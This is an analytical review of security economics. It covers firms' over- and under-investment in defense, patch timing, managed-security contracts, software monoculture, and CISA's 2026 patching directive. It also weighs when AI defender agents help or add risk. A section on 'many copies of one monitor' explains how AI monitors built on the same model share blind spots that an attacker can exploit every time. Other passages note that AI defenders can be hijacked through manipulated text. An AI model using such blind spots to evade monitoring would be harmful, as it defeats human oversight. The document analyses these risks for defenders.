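*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) starts with a single attacker who sees how well each firm protects itself and attacks the least protected. For example, suppose ten firms would each lose $10 million in a breach and could each buy full protection for $2 million. If none has any protection, the attacker picks one at random, and the ten together lose $10 million. Any one firm can avoid the attack by protecting itself slightly better than the rest, which costs it very little. The others have the same incentive, so the firms keep outspending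 one another until all ten have full protection, at a total cost of $20 million. No firm can then cut back, because the attacker would be certain to choose it.

In this model, protecting every firm is best for the group only if a breach would cost at least as much as protecting them all, which here is $20 million. If a breach would cost less, the firms overspend. The waste grows in proportion to the number of firms in the simple version of the model, but stays within a fixed bound in a more general version.

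The result assumes that there is one attack, however much protection the firms buy. If good defenses deter some attackers altogether, protection benefits the neighbors too. The result also assumes that the attacker cannot strike every firm. AI weakens this assumption, because an attacker whose break-ins cost as little as those in the Zero Energy test need not choose between ten firms. But if people still have to negotiate each ransom, their time could limit the number of victims, so one firm's protection could still shift attacks to others.

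Attackers can move to other firms and spread through connected networks at the same time. Lou and colleagues studied the combined effect using calculations on artificial networks and real power grids, and found that defenders can spend too much on security as well as too little. When failures rarely spread, dividing control among more defenders led to more overspending. When failures spread easily, dividing it among a moderate number led to serious underspending, but dividing it among many could come close to the best result, presumably because the two effects offset each other.

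A well-chosen charge could correct the error in either direction. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) models a large network in which firms are attacked both directly and through their neighbors. Under a mild technical condition, if each firm's costs include the harm it causes others, the choice that is best for the firm is also best for the network. In the one-firm example, that would mean charging $0.7 million a year for the agent with broad access and $0.14 million for the one with narrow access, and the firm would then choose the on-call staff. La regards measuring the harm correctly as a key difficulty, and for AI defenders there is very little to measure it with.

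### When to install a patch, and who decides

A defender that can patch without approval can install a fix within minutes of its release. This is sometimes too early, because if the patch is faulty, those who install it at once are among the first to find out. But the flaw stays open until the patch is installed. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) cites Cavusoglu and co-authors (2008) among the studies of when vendors should release patches and when users should apply them.

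Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Each day without the patch brings a 0.1% chance of a $10 million break-in, an expected cost of $10,000 a day. On the day of release, the patch has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million outage, an expected cost of $100,000. That chance halves every two days as other users find and report faults. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the expected outage cost falls by more than $10,000 a day, which it does for about three and a half days.

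If attackers become three times as active, the best delay drops to about ten hours. At three and a half times, the firm should install the patch immediately. Faster attacks can therefore make a previously sensible delay harmful, and a person who needs a day to approve the patch would then be too slow. The calculation also assumes that other users have already installed the patch. If every firm had an agent that patched immediately, none could learn from another's experience, and a faulty patch would hit them all at once.

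Many users wait far longer to install patches than any such calculation could justify. On March 14, 2017, Microsoft patched the flaw that the WannaCry ransomware used two months later to attack over 200,000 computers. A month after that, the NotPetya malware spread through the same flaw and cost the shipping company Maersk alone between $200 million and $300 million. August and colleagues attribute such delays largely to incentives, because testing and installing patches is expensive. They cite estimates of around $1,000 per server.

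In their model, an unpatched user's chance of being hit is the chance that an attack appears multiplied by the share of users who haven't patched. (They add a separate risk that doesn't depend on other users.) Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of appearing and would cost a user $10,000. If 40% of users are unpatched, the expected loss is $2,000, and paying $1,000 to patch is worthwhile. If only 10% are unpatched, the expected loss falls to $500, and patching costs more than it saves.

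In the patching model, a firm has less reason to protect itself when others do, whereas in Kunreuther and Heal's airline model it has more. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether a firm's protection works against attacks that come through others. A patched machine is safe from a worm that needs the flaw, wherever the worm comes from, but screening bags at check-in doesn't stop a bomb in a transferred bag. An AI defender that only patches is closer to the first model, while one that guards the outer edge of a network but trusts its partners is closer to the second. Wide adoption could therefore slow further adoption if defenders mainly patch, or speed it up if they mainly guard the edge.

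August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, compared letting users decide whether to patch, requiring them to patch, paying them a rebate for patching and taxing use of the software. For commercial software with a high security risk and high patching costs, the rebate was best for both the vendor's profits and society. An earlier version of the same title, Tunca (2004), concluded that mandatory patching was generally unhelpful. A mandate imposes patching costs even on people who get little value from the software. An AI agent that made patching much cheaper would weaken that objection, provided it didn't bring a comparable risk of outages or hijackings.

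August and colleagues propose that vendors charge for the right to refuse patches. Users who give up the right pay less, and the vendor updates their machines automatically. This greatly reduces the number of unpatched users and raises the vendor's profit. Society can still be worse off when automatic patching is cheap, because the vendor's pricing drives some people away from the software and leads others to choose a worse form of protection. AI may well make automatic patching cheaper, so this problem could become more important.

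August and colleagues count inconvenience, configuration and patches that make a system unstable as the costs of automatic updates. Their examples include the cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX, which lost $14 million after failing to test a software update properly. They do not count the risk that an attacker takes over the updater. That risk would reduce the benefit that automatic updating brings to everyone else, and could outweigh it if one hijacked updater reached enough machines.

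### The harm a firm passes on

The most recent of these models is about AI agents. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee prove that firms invest too little in prevention when a break-in at one can spread to others. They use "prevention" to mean removing the possibility of the worst outcomes, for example by patching a flaw or taking a dangerous permission away from an agent. They separately treat detection and the risk from many firms sharing one AI model.

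The argument is easiest to follow with two firms that can infect each other. Let x₁ and x₂ be their levels of prevention, from 0 to 1. A firm with no prevention has a direct risk λ, and a fraction t of each firm's total risk passes to the other. Their total risks are:

R₁ = λ(1 − x₁) + tR₂

R₂ = λ(1 − x₂) + tR₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives R₁ = λ[(1 − x₁) + t(1 − x₂)] / (1 − t²). Extra prevention at firm 1 therefore lowers its own risk at a rate of λ/(1 − t²) and firm 2's risk at a rate of tλ/(1 − t²).

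Let w be the loss from a break-in, and let prevention cost κx²/2, so that each additional unit costs more than the one before. Firm 1 adds prevention until the next unit costs as much as it saves the firm, which happens at x = wλ / [κ(1 − t²)]. If it also counted the savings to firm 2, it would continue to x = wλ(1 + t) / [κ(1 − t²)], which is the best level for both firms together and 1 + t times the level each chooses. The two levels are equal only when t is zero, meaning that nothing spreads.

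Theorem 5.22 extends this to any number of firms, as long as contagion is weak enough for the risks to stay finite. Each firm considers the risk it passes on that eventually returns to it, but ignores the risk it passes to everyone else. The shortfall is proportional to the firm's reach, which is summed over every route through the network, with less weight on longer routes. A software supplier with thousands of customers would therefore fall much further short than a shop that nobody else depends on.

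Nagaraj and Lee then apply the theorem to an artificial network of 200 firms, in which a break-in at one can spread directly to six others on average. Requiring each firm to adopt the level of prevention best for the whole network cuts expected harm by 39.1% compared with letting firms choose their own. The paper's formulas imply that average prevention would rise from about 0.13 to about 0.43.

The 39.1% reduction in harm does not include the cost of the additional prevention. A rough calculation from the same formulas suggests that harm and prevention costs together fall by only about 14%. The 39.1% figure also depends heavily on how easily break-ins spread, and halving the contagion strength would shrink it to less than 10%. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their parameters are illustrative, so the simulation shows how the theorem works but does not estimate how much a real mandate would achieve.

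They also argue that firms can't solve this problem by coordinating. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so there is no better equilibrium to move to. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, by contrast, a firm may protect itself once it expects its partner to do so. Only a required minimum or fewer connections between firms would close the gap, though a charge of the kind La describes should also work in principle.

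The models disagree because they combine risks differently. Nagaraj and Lee add the risks together, while Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second breach costs nothing extra, which makes a firm's own protection less valuable when its partner is exposed. In the two-firm model, this assumption lowers the most a firm will pay for protection by pqL. On a $10 million loss, that is $200,000 when p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, but only $2,000 when p = 0.02 and q = 0.01. Coordination therefore matters mainly when attacks are common or a firm has many exposed partners. In other cases, Nagaraj and Lee's model is the better guide, and a trade association's encouragement would achieve little unless backed by a rule.

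Their theorem supports more prevention, but it supports adopting an autonomous defender only if the agent reduces the risk a firm passes on to others. An agent that patches quickly may reduce that risk, but one with broad standing access may increase it, and the same reasoning would then favor a rule limiting its permissions. The right minimum level of prevention would also vary from firm to firm, so a regulator would need to know which firms can infect which others, and few firms could fully list even their own connections.

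## Economic models of outsourced and shared defense

Most firms would probably buy an AI defender rather than build one, often from a supplier that serves many other firms or relies on the same underlying model as its competitors. The supplier then decides how much care to take, and a single fault or break-in at the supplier can affect all its customers. Economists studied both problems in managed security services years before anyone sold AI agents for this work.

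### Contracts between customers and providers

A customer can check that its provider sends a report every month, but not how carefully the provider examined the logs. A year without a known breach may mean that the provider did good work, that it was lucky, or that nobody noticed a breach. Ke, Hui and Yue (2013) argue that because customers know less than the provider does, the provider has an incentive to cheat them.

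The provider also bears little of the loss. Managed-services agreements usually cap each side's liability to the other for direct damages at a multiple of the fees, according to *Navigating Service Provider Liability in Managed Security Services Agreements* (2024), a note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. Suppose the fee is $200,000 a year, the cap is twice the fee, and a breach costs the customer $10 million. The provider pays at most $400,000, or 4% of the loss. Extra work that cuts the yearly chance of a breach by five percentage points would prevent an average loss of $500,000 a year but save the provider at most $20,000. A provider that considered only its liability would not do the work if it cost more than that.

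Fear of losing customers gives the provider another reason to take care, but only if breaches are discovered. Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2013), in *Outsourcing Information Security*, model a firm and a provider, neither of which can be sure whether a breach has happened, because finding one often takes specialized effort. Firms usually hire a single provider for both prevention and detection. In the model, this arrangement gives the provider a strong reason not to put effort into detection.

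For example, suppose the provider owes $1 million for each breach the customer learns about, and the customer would discover 40% of breaches by itself. A provider that finds a breach pays $1 million if it reports it, but expects to pay only $0.4 million if it keeps quiet. The provider does even better by not looking for breaches, because it also saves the cost of the search.

Some security experts recommend hiring a second provider for detection, since it would have no failures of its own to hide. Cezar and colleagues find that this restores the incentive to detect, but the interests of the firm and its providers diverge in new ways, and the firm loses the advantage of having one team do two related jobs. The outcome can be worse than with a single provider.

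Cezar and colleagues propose a contract that improves on both arrangements in several respects. G5 Cyber Security's *Want Better Security?*, a short news item about research from 2010, describes what may be an early version. The provider pays a penalty for a breach but earns a reward if it reveals the breach itself. In the example above, a reward of more than $0.6 million would make revealing a breach cheaper than hiding it. The reward has to stay below $1 million, or the provider would profit from breaches. Because the reward also reduces what each breach costs the provider, the customer would need a higher penalty to keep the incentive for prevention as strong.

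A supplier whose AI agent both patches machines and investigates alerts is in the same position as the single provider. The agent has no fees to protect, but the supplier decides what the agent looks for and reports. AI may make the supplier's effort easier to observe, because customers can demand a log of every action and plant test intrusions to see whether the agent catches them. However, a log is better evidence of how much the agent did than of how well it performed, and the supplier could switch to a cheaper model without telling anyone.

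Making the security provider pay for the whole loss would weaken the customer's incentive to protect itself. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2021) illustrates this with the breach at the retailer Target, which exposed data on more than 100 million customers and cost the company $148 million. Target's security provider, FireEye, had warned it, but Target failed to act. If FireEye had been liable for the full loss, Target would have had even less reason to respond.

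Economists call it double moral hazard when each side can do less than it should without the other being able to tell. In *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, Lee, Geng and Raghunathan show that the standard refund-based contract can't solve this problem. HKUST describes two alternatives from Hui, Ke and their co-researchers. One varies the provider's liability with the customer's effort, and the other compensates the customer only if its effort exceeds a threshold. Both can produce the best outcome for society, but the threshold contract works better in realistic conditions because nobody has to verify the customer's effort completely. For an AI defender, the threshold might require the customer to keep the agent's permissions within an agreed list and have someone on call who can stop it.

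An autonomous defender could have acted on FireEye's warning without waiting for Target. This argument for autonomy applies even to slow attacks, since they also succeed if the customer ignores every alert. But autonomy also makes security depend more on how careful the supplier is, and a liability cap leaves the supplier little reason to be more careful.

### One provider for many firms

A provider that serves many firms has a reason to consider harm that each firm would ignore. In the two-firm example based on Kunreuther and Heal's model, neither firm buys protection at $2.4 million, and each expects to lose $2.8 million. A provider could charge each firm $2.6 million to protect both, make a profit and leave both firms better off.

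Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2013) reach this conclusion more generally in *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks*, which compares managed security with cyberinsurance and with risk pooling, in which firms share one another's losses. Insurance alone doesn't correct firms' spending on security when their risks are connected. Pooling can help when firms overspend because each one's protection pushes attacks onto others. But firms have no incentive to join a pool when they underspend because their protection benefits others. A shared security provider can improve spending because it takes the effects on all its customers into account.

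However, Zhao and colleagues find that all firms will outsource only if there are few of them. The two-firm example suggests why. If one firm signs up, the other faces only direct attacks, which cost it $2 million on average, so it would rather stay out than pay $2.6 million. The provider could refuse to serve either firm unless both sign. With hundreds of firms, one firm's refusal would cancel the whole deal, so few would believe the threat. In an earlier version of the study, Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2009) found that even a monopoly provider may prefer not to serve every firm.

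The provider must also benefit from preventing its customers' losses. It does if customers recognize good protection and pay more for it, or if the provider has to pay for breaches. But customers have trouble seeing how much effort the provider makes, which weakens the first incentive, and liability caps weaken the second. A real provider therefore probably gives those losses less weight than the provider in the model does.

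Rowe (2007), in *Will Outsourcing IT Security Lead to a Higher Social Level of Security?*, also looks at how a firm's outsourcing of security benefits others, and notes that many firms see no clear net gain for themselves. If the benefits to others are large, too few firms outsource. If sharing a provider creates enough new risk, too many do.

*Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2012) models the risk that a security provider's clients become exposed to one another through its systems. In the model, the provider chooses how much effort to make and how many clients to serve. A mandatory security standard makes the provider work harder but also leads it to take on more clients.

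Suppose the extra effort lowers each client's risk of a direct attack from 10% to 4%, while each client adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of an attack through the provider. If the provider grows from 20 clients to 100, the risk of an attack through it rises from 2% to 10%. The original clients' total risk then rises from 12% to 14%, although firms that previously had no protection may still gain. Hui and colleagues find that a high enough standard makes society worse off, and that making compliance verifiable can increase the loss. They therefore doubt the value of certifying or auditing managed security services. The model doesn't support so strong a conclusion for AI defenders, because an audit could also check whether the provider keeps its clients separate.

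### The monoculture debate

Correlated failure happens when many organizations fail at once because they rely on the same component. In July 2024, for example, a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled Windows machines around the world. The best-known warning about correlated failure is *CyberInsecurity* (2003), in which Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk, because an attack that worked on one machine would work on most of the others. They compared this to farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field grows the same variety. EDRi, a European digital-rights group, reported that the paper called for government intervention and that the consulting company @Stake fired Geer, its chief technology officer, over it.

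Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed with the technology news site The Register that the underlying problem was the poor design of Microsoft's software, and that its popularity only magnified the damage. On this view, a well-designed monoculture could in theory be safe. For an AI defender, this would mean focusing on making one model very hard to hijack, which is difficult while language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

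Geer (2005) later described the choice more evenly in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, writing that organizations could embrace monoculture because identical machines allow consistent risk management, or avoid it to survive an attack. He estimated that about 30% of laptops at security conferences ran Apple's operating system and 35% ran versions of Linux, and concluded that a single failure had almost no chance of spreading through the whole audience.

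Suppose 100 firms rely on one supplier for their defenses, and that supplier has a 1% chance of failing each year. On average, one firm a year loses its defenses, but the losses all come at once, when the supplier fails. If ten independent suppliers with the same failure rate serve ten firms each, the average is still one firm a year, but a simultaneous failure of all 100 is almost impossible. Supplier diversity is therefore valuable to the extent that 100 failures at once do more than 100 times the damage of one, for example because there aren't enough specialists to repair everything.

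*Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management* (Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, 2011) models this kind of bottleneck within a single firm's network. Machines with the same software share its flaws, so they fail together and wait longer for repair. A firm that considers only the convenience of uniform software will use too much of it, but mixing software also has costs and is worthwhile only under certain conditions.

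Using more than one supplier can also make a firm less safe. If a firm gives two suppliers' agents full access to its network, an attacker needs to hijack only one of them. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of being hijacked, the firm's risk rises from 1% with one agent to 1.99% with two. Using two suppliers makes more sense when each protects a different part of the network, or when one can only read data.

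Varying a single product can provide some of the benefits of using several. In March 2006, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to make attacks harder to repeat across machines. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer felt "total vindication". Copies of a language model are usually identical, so text that manipulates one has a good chance of manipulating the others, although different instructions and permissions can change the result.

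### A shared model as a target

Accidental failures don't become more likely just because more firms depend on a component, but attacks may. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who chooses between a model that many firms share and a single firm elsewhere. Let K be the number of firms that share the model, M the harm an attack does to each of them, and λ the value the attacker places on each unit of harm. Attacking the shared model costs c to carry out and brings an expected punishment P, while attacking the single firm does harm v and costs d. The attacker prefers the shared model when λMK − c − P is greater than λv − d, which means when:

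K > (c + P − d + λv) / (λM)

In the numerical example, an attacker who wants money and fears punishment switches to the shared model at 36 firms, while one who mainly wants to cause disruption switches at five. Stronger security and a higher risk of punishment both raise the threshold.

The attacker can also decide how hard to try. Nagaraj and Lee assume that each increase in the probability of success costs the attacker more than the last, so the attacker's best choice of probability is proportional to the number of firms, K. With their illustrative parameters, it is K/2,000, or 0.5% for 10 firms and 5% for 100. Expected losses across the group are K times this probability, so they grow with the square of K, and ten times as many firms expect to lose 100 times as much.

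Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by the average harm per firm in the worst 5% of outcomes. This average rises from 0.16 with one firm to 1.15 with 100, where it stops rising because successful attacks then make up all of the worst 5%. If the chance of attack were fixed at 3%, the average would be 0.75 for any number of firms. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that any regulatory charge for relying on a shared model should increase as more firms rely on it.

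The result depends on the cost of an attack staying the same as the supplier grows. A supplier with 1,000 customers can afford better security than one with ten. If it spends enough that each new customer raises the attacker's costs by at least as much as the attacker's gain, the shared model never becomes more attractive to attackers. Liability caps make it doubtful that suppliers would spend this much voluntarily. The attacker's response to cheaper tools is also uncertain, because *Managing Security Outsourcing in the Presence of Strategic Hackers* finds that a more efficient hacker does not necessarily put in more effort. In the same model, hackers abandon less valuable targets, which is consistent with a preference for large suppliers.

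Nagaraj and Lee argue that most attacks come from criminals who prefer easy, isolated targets, while the worst disasters would come from attackers who seldom strike. If they are right, a record of few serious incidents at shared suppliers is weak evidence of safety. But this argument also makes their claim harder to test, because the record would look the same if such attackers were too rare to matter.

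### Many copies of one monitor

A supplier might propose using several AI monitors to check one another. Suppose N monitors each estimate how suspicious an event is, and the errors in their estimates have variance s². If r is the correlation between any two monitors' errors, the average of the N estimates has an error variance of:

s²((1 − r)/N + r)

Only the first term shrinks as the number of monitors grows. The second is the error they share, which averaging can't remove.

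| Monitors | Error variance if independent (r = 0) | Error variance if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s² | s² |
| 4 | 0.25s² | 0.475s² |
| 10 | 0.1s² | 0.37s² |
| 100 | 0.01s² | 0.307s² |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from ten monitors to 100 barely helps, and four independent monitors are better than any number of correlated ones. Nagaraj and Lee apply the formula to monitors built on the same model, which are likely to share blind spots. The 0.3 is only an example, since the correlation would depend on the models and the kind of attack.

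Security teams often raise an alarm if any single monitor detects an attack, instead of averaging the results. A shared blind spot limits this method too. Suppose each monitor misses 20% of attacks. Three independent monitors would all miss an attack only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three would miss about 10% of attacks. An attacker who found the blind spot could use it every time, and the miss rate would approach 100%.

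Under the proposal to hire a second provider for detection, that provider would have no reason to hide the first one's failures, but it may not notice them if both build on the same language model. Customers would need to ask which model each product uses. But even models from different developers may make similar mistakes if they learned from similar data.

### Detection and displaced attacks

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that better detection pushes attackers toward methods that defenders can't detect. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a detectable channel and an undetectable one, with diminishing returns in each. Irreversible harm, such as permanent data loss, happens through the undetectable channel. As the defender spends more on detection, effort in the detectable channel achieves less, so the attacker shifts effort to the undetectable one.

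The table follows from their formulas and parameters. Its last three columns are in the model's own units of harm.

| Spending on detection | Effort on the undetectable channel | Undetectable harm | Detectable harm | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.15 | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Undetectable harm rises by a factor of 2.7, as Nagaraj and Lee report, but total harm falls by more than 60%. Total harm would fall with other parameters too, because the attacker already divides effort between two options to do as much harm as possible, and making one option worse can't raise that maximum.

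Detection therefore makes the defender worse off only if irreversible harm counts much more than reversible harm. Over the whole range in the table, it would have to count about 3.7 times as much, before subtracting the cost of detection. The first unit of spending is worthwhile up to a weight of about 4.7, but going from two units to four is worthwhile only up to about 2.1. A firm that considers a permanent loss three times as bad as a temporary one should therefore buy some detection, but not increase it from two units to four. A weight above 4.7 is plausible for a hospital that could lose its patient records, but less plausible for a shop with good backups.

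The result also requires the attacker's effort to be fixed. An attacker that could buy unlimited effort at a constant price would spend on each channel until further spending there was unprofitable. Better detection would reduce its spending on the detectable channel without making the undetectable one any more profitable, so no effort would move. A gang with ten skilled hackers is closer to the fixed case, because people who give up on one method are free to try another. An AI attacker that can run as many attacks as its owner will pay for, at prices like the $168 median in the Zero Energy test, is closer to the constant-price case. Cheap AI attacks may therefore weaken the argument about displacement, even as they increase the total number of attacks.

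Another assumption is that monitoring can't stop an irreversible event, because the event takes no time. This is realistic for a bank transfer that nobody can recall. But ransomware attackers usually have to move through a network before they encrypt it, and a defender that detects them before then can prevent the permanent damage. Nagaraj and Lee count endpoint detection and response as detection, although it works as prevention when it isolates a machine in time.

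### Dividing a budget between detection and prevention

These assumptions also affect their advice on spending. Nagaraj and Lee give a defender a budget of B to divide between detection, D, and prevention, B − D. In their example, the total risk is:

e^(−D) + λ(1 + D)e^(−2(B − D))

Here λ is the attacker's capability. The first term is reversible harm, which detection reduces. The second is irreversible harm. Prevention reduces it, but detection increases it by displacing attacks. With a budget of 1, the defender should spend nothing on detection once λ reaches e²/3, or about 2.46. At 1.5 times that value, spending everything on prevention gives a risk of 1.50, while an even split gives 2.65.

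The threshold rises quickly with the budget. Doubling the budget raises it to about 18.2, so a well-funded defender should keep buying detection against much stronger attackers. The result depends mostly on the assumption that detection never prevents irreversible harm. If early containment sometimes does prevent it, the case for spending nothing on detection becomes much weaker. Displacement matters less, since removing it would raise the threshold for a budget of 1 only to about 3.69.

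### Whether a patching agent counts as prevention

Nagaraj and Lee recommend using defensive AI for prevention, which they say includes patching. A patch fits their definition because it closes a way into the system that attackers can't reopen by becoming more skilled. But an agent that deploys patches has write access to every machine it maintains, and that access is itself the kind of dangerous capability that Nagaraj and Lee want defenders to remove.

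It therefore makes sense to classify the patch separately from the agent that installs it. An agent that finds flaws and proposes fixes supports prevention without being able to change the machines. Letting it deploy those fixes speeds up prevention but adds a new way to attack every customer. Nagaraj and Lee also describe prevention as a lasting improvement, unlike detection, which needs constant renewal. Patching shares features of both because each fix lasts but new flaws keep appearing, so an agent that must deal with them all needs continuing access.

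Their formula for attacks on a shared model can show when the added danger outweighs the benefit. Suppose an agent's patches reduce each customer's yearly risk of a severe breach by two percentage points, and the chance that attackers hijack the supplier is K/2,000 for K customers. Suppose also that a hijacking would harm each customer as much as a severe breach. With 20 customers, the risk of a hijacking is 1%, so each customer's overall risk falls by one point. With 40, it is 2%, which cancels the benefit.

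The group gains most at 20 customers, but a twenty-first firm would still join because it would benefit and ignores the extra danger to the others. Firms would keep joining until there were about 40 customers and nobody gained anything. This is another security externality, and it arises even if every firm judges its own risk correctly.

Narrower access reduces both the damage from a hijacking and the chance of one. Suppose it cuts each customer's loss and the attacker's gain by four fifths. The smaller gain lowers the chance of a hijacking to K/10,000. The expected loss per customer is then 25 times smaller, and the agent's benefit exceeds it until the supplier has 1,000 customers. Even if the restrictions made the agent half as effective at preventing breaches, up to 500 firms could share it before the risk of a hijacking canceled the benefit.

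## Government deadlines and insurance terms

A firm has little reason to consider the harm its security choices do to others unless an outsider, such as a government or an insurer, gives it one. A government can order organizations to patch by a certain date, and an insurer can pay less to organizations that didn't patch in time. Either could push organizations toward autonomous defenders by requiring their use or by setting deadlines that human staff can't meet.

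### CISA's patching directive

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, 2026. *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. The deadline for each flaw depends on the four ranking factors described earlier: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether it gives them total control.

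Agencies answer the question about exposure themselves, and CISA publishes answers to the others. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, gives the deadline for all 16 combinations:

| Other risk factors present | Flaw not in the KEV catalog | Flaw in the KEV catalog |
|---|---|---|
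| None | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| Total control | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| Publicly exposed | 60 days | 14 days |
| Automatable | 60 days | 14 days |
| Automatable, total control | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Publicly exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days |
| Publicly exposed, total control | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Publicly exposed, automatable, total control | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

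The three-day deadline applies when a flaw meets at least three of the four criteria for danger. News reports often illustrate it with a flaw that meets all four, which makes the rule look narrower than it is. The forensic check, a search for signs that an attacker has already broken in, applies to flaws with a three-day deadline that are in the catalog and give an attacker total control.

The previous directive gave agencies 14 days to fix newer flaws in the catalog and six months to fix older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). The new directive gives them more time only for flaws outside the catalog.

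A deadline can also change after it has started to run. Suppose a flaw in the catalog gives attackers total control of a public web server, but they can't automate the exploit. The agency has three days to fix the flaw, but the deadline moves to 14 days if it takes the server off the public internet. *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026) notes that agencies may also disable or remove the vulnerable software instead of fixing it. One administrator who is authorized to disconnect a server can therefore meet a deadline that the patching process would miss.

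IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that the days are calendar days, so a three-day period that starts on a Friday evening includes the weekend. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the agency chose three days rather than 24 hours because it wanted a deadline that agencies should be able to meet, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Because CISA based it partly on what agencies can manage, the deadline is weak evidence that human approval has become too slow.

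Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls the timelines for agencies "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch. An AI agent that deploys patches can't help with those flaws, though one that writes temporary protections might.

### How many flaws fall in the strictest tier

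Butera told reporters that at one large agency, only about 1% of flaws need fixing within three days and about 60% can wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. These figures have been widely repeated, and AFCEA's account presents them as if they described federal agencies in general. CISA may well have chosen a typical agency, but one agency can't show how much the figures vary. An agency that runs many public websites would presumably have more urgent flaws than one whose systems are mostly internal.

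Tenable describes the 1% as a share of "vulnerability instances", which normally means that one flaw on 500 machines counts 500 times. An agency with a million instances would have about 10,000 in the three-day tier. Fixing them could take 10,000 separate repairs, or a few updates that software the agency already uses can send to every machine at once.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's work on the KEV catalog and is now at the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to come up often. His view is compatible with the 1% figure. CISA added more than 110 flaws to the catalog in the seven months to May 2026, or three to four a week. If a third of them fell into the strictest tier, an agency that used all the affected products would face a new three-day deadline about once a week, even if those flaws made up a tiny share of its backlog. Beardsley doubts that more than a hundred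 agencies can keep to such a schedule.

CISA has already set short deadlines in individual cases. On Tuesday, October 27, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one for flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The directive's own timetable becomes mandatory on December 7, 2026, so there is no record yet of how many agencies meet it.

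Sorting the flaws may take more work than CISA's description suggests. Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA's published ratings cover only 45.8% of listed flaws, and agencies must assess the rest themselves. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing ratings. Tenable, which sells software for ranking flaws, argues that human analysts can't answer four questions about thousands of flaws on thousands of machines. Both are probably right that agencies need software to rank flaws, but such software needs only read access.

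### The forensic check

The directive is vague about what a forensic check involves. IANS Research expects that agencies will mostly search their logs for known traces of an attack. CISA's separate guidance is more specific, and Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarizes its recommended schedule, which starts when CISA adds a flaw to the catalog:

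| Hours after listing | Recommended work |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Decide whether the flaw needs a forensic check and, if so, call in the response team |
| 2 to 24 | Save evidence that would vanish when a machine loses power, then install the patch |
| 6 to 24 | Begin containing the affected systems |
| 24 to 48 | Look for stolen data, hidden access and movement to other machines |
| 48 to 72 | Write a report with a timeline and recommendations |

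The two-hour step puts more pressure on staffing than the three-day deadline. An agency with nobody on duty at night would miss the two-hour step whenever CISA listed a flaw in the evening. An AI agent could read the notice, check the agency's inventory and call someone without needing permission to change any machine.

The schedule is also a reason not to patch as fast as possible. An agent that installed a patch and restarted a server within minutes could erase the evidence in the server's memory. The guidance also advises agencies to coordinate containment with evidence collection, because cutting off a machine too early can alert the intruder. An autonomous defender would need to follow the same order of steps, and a customer would have to check that it did.

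### How the directive reaches suppliers

The directive binds federal civilian agencies but excludes national security systems and certain systems that the military and intelligence agencies run. It covers systems that a company operates for a civilian agency, including cloud services, but CISA holds the agency responsible for the deadline. A contractor has a direct duty only if its contract creates one. The directive requires agencies to review their contracts, and Wiley Rein expects contracting officers to start adding the requirements.

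Cloud suppliers face the most immediate pressure. FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for government use, had planned to make its new rules on flaws mandatory in June 2027. After the directive came out, FedRAMP (2026) moved the date to December 7, 2026. Suppliers that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. For a company that sells mainly to the government, losing certification is a stronger threat than anything CISA can do to an agency.

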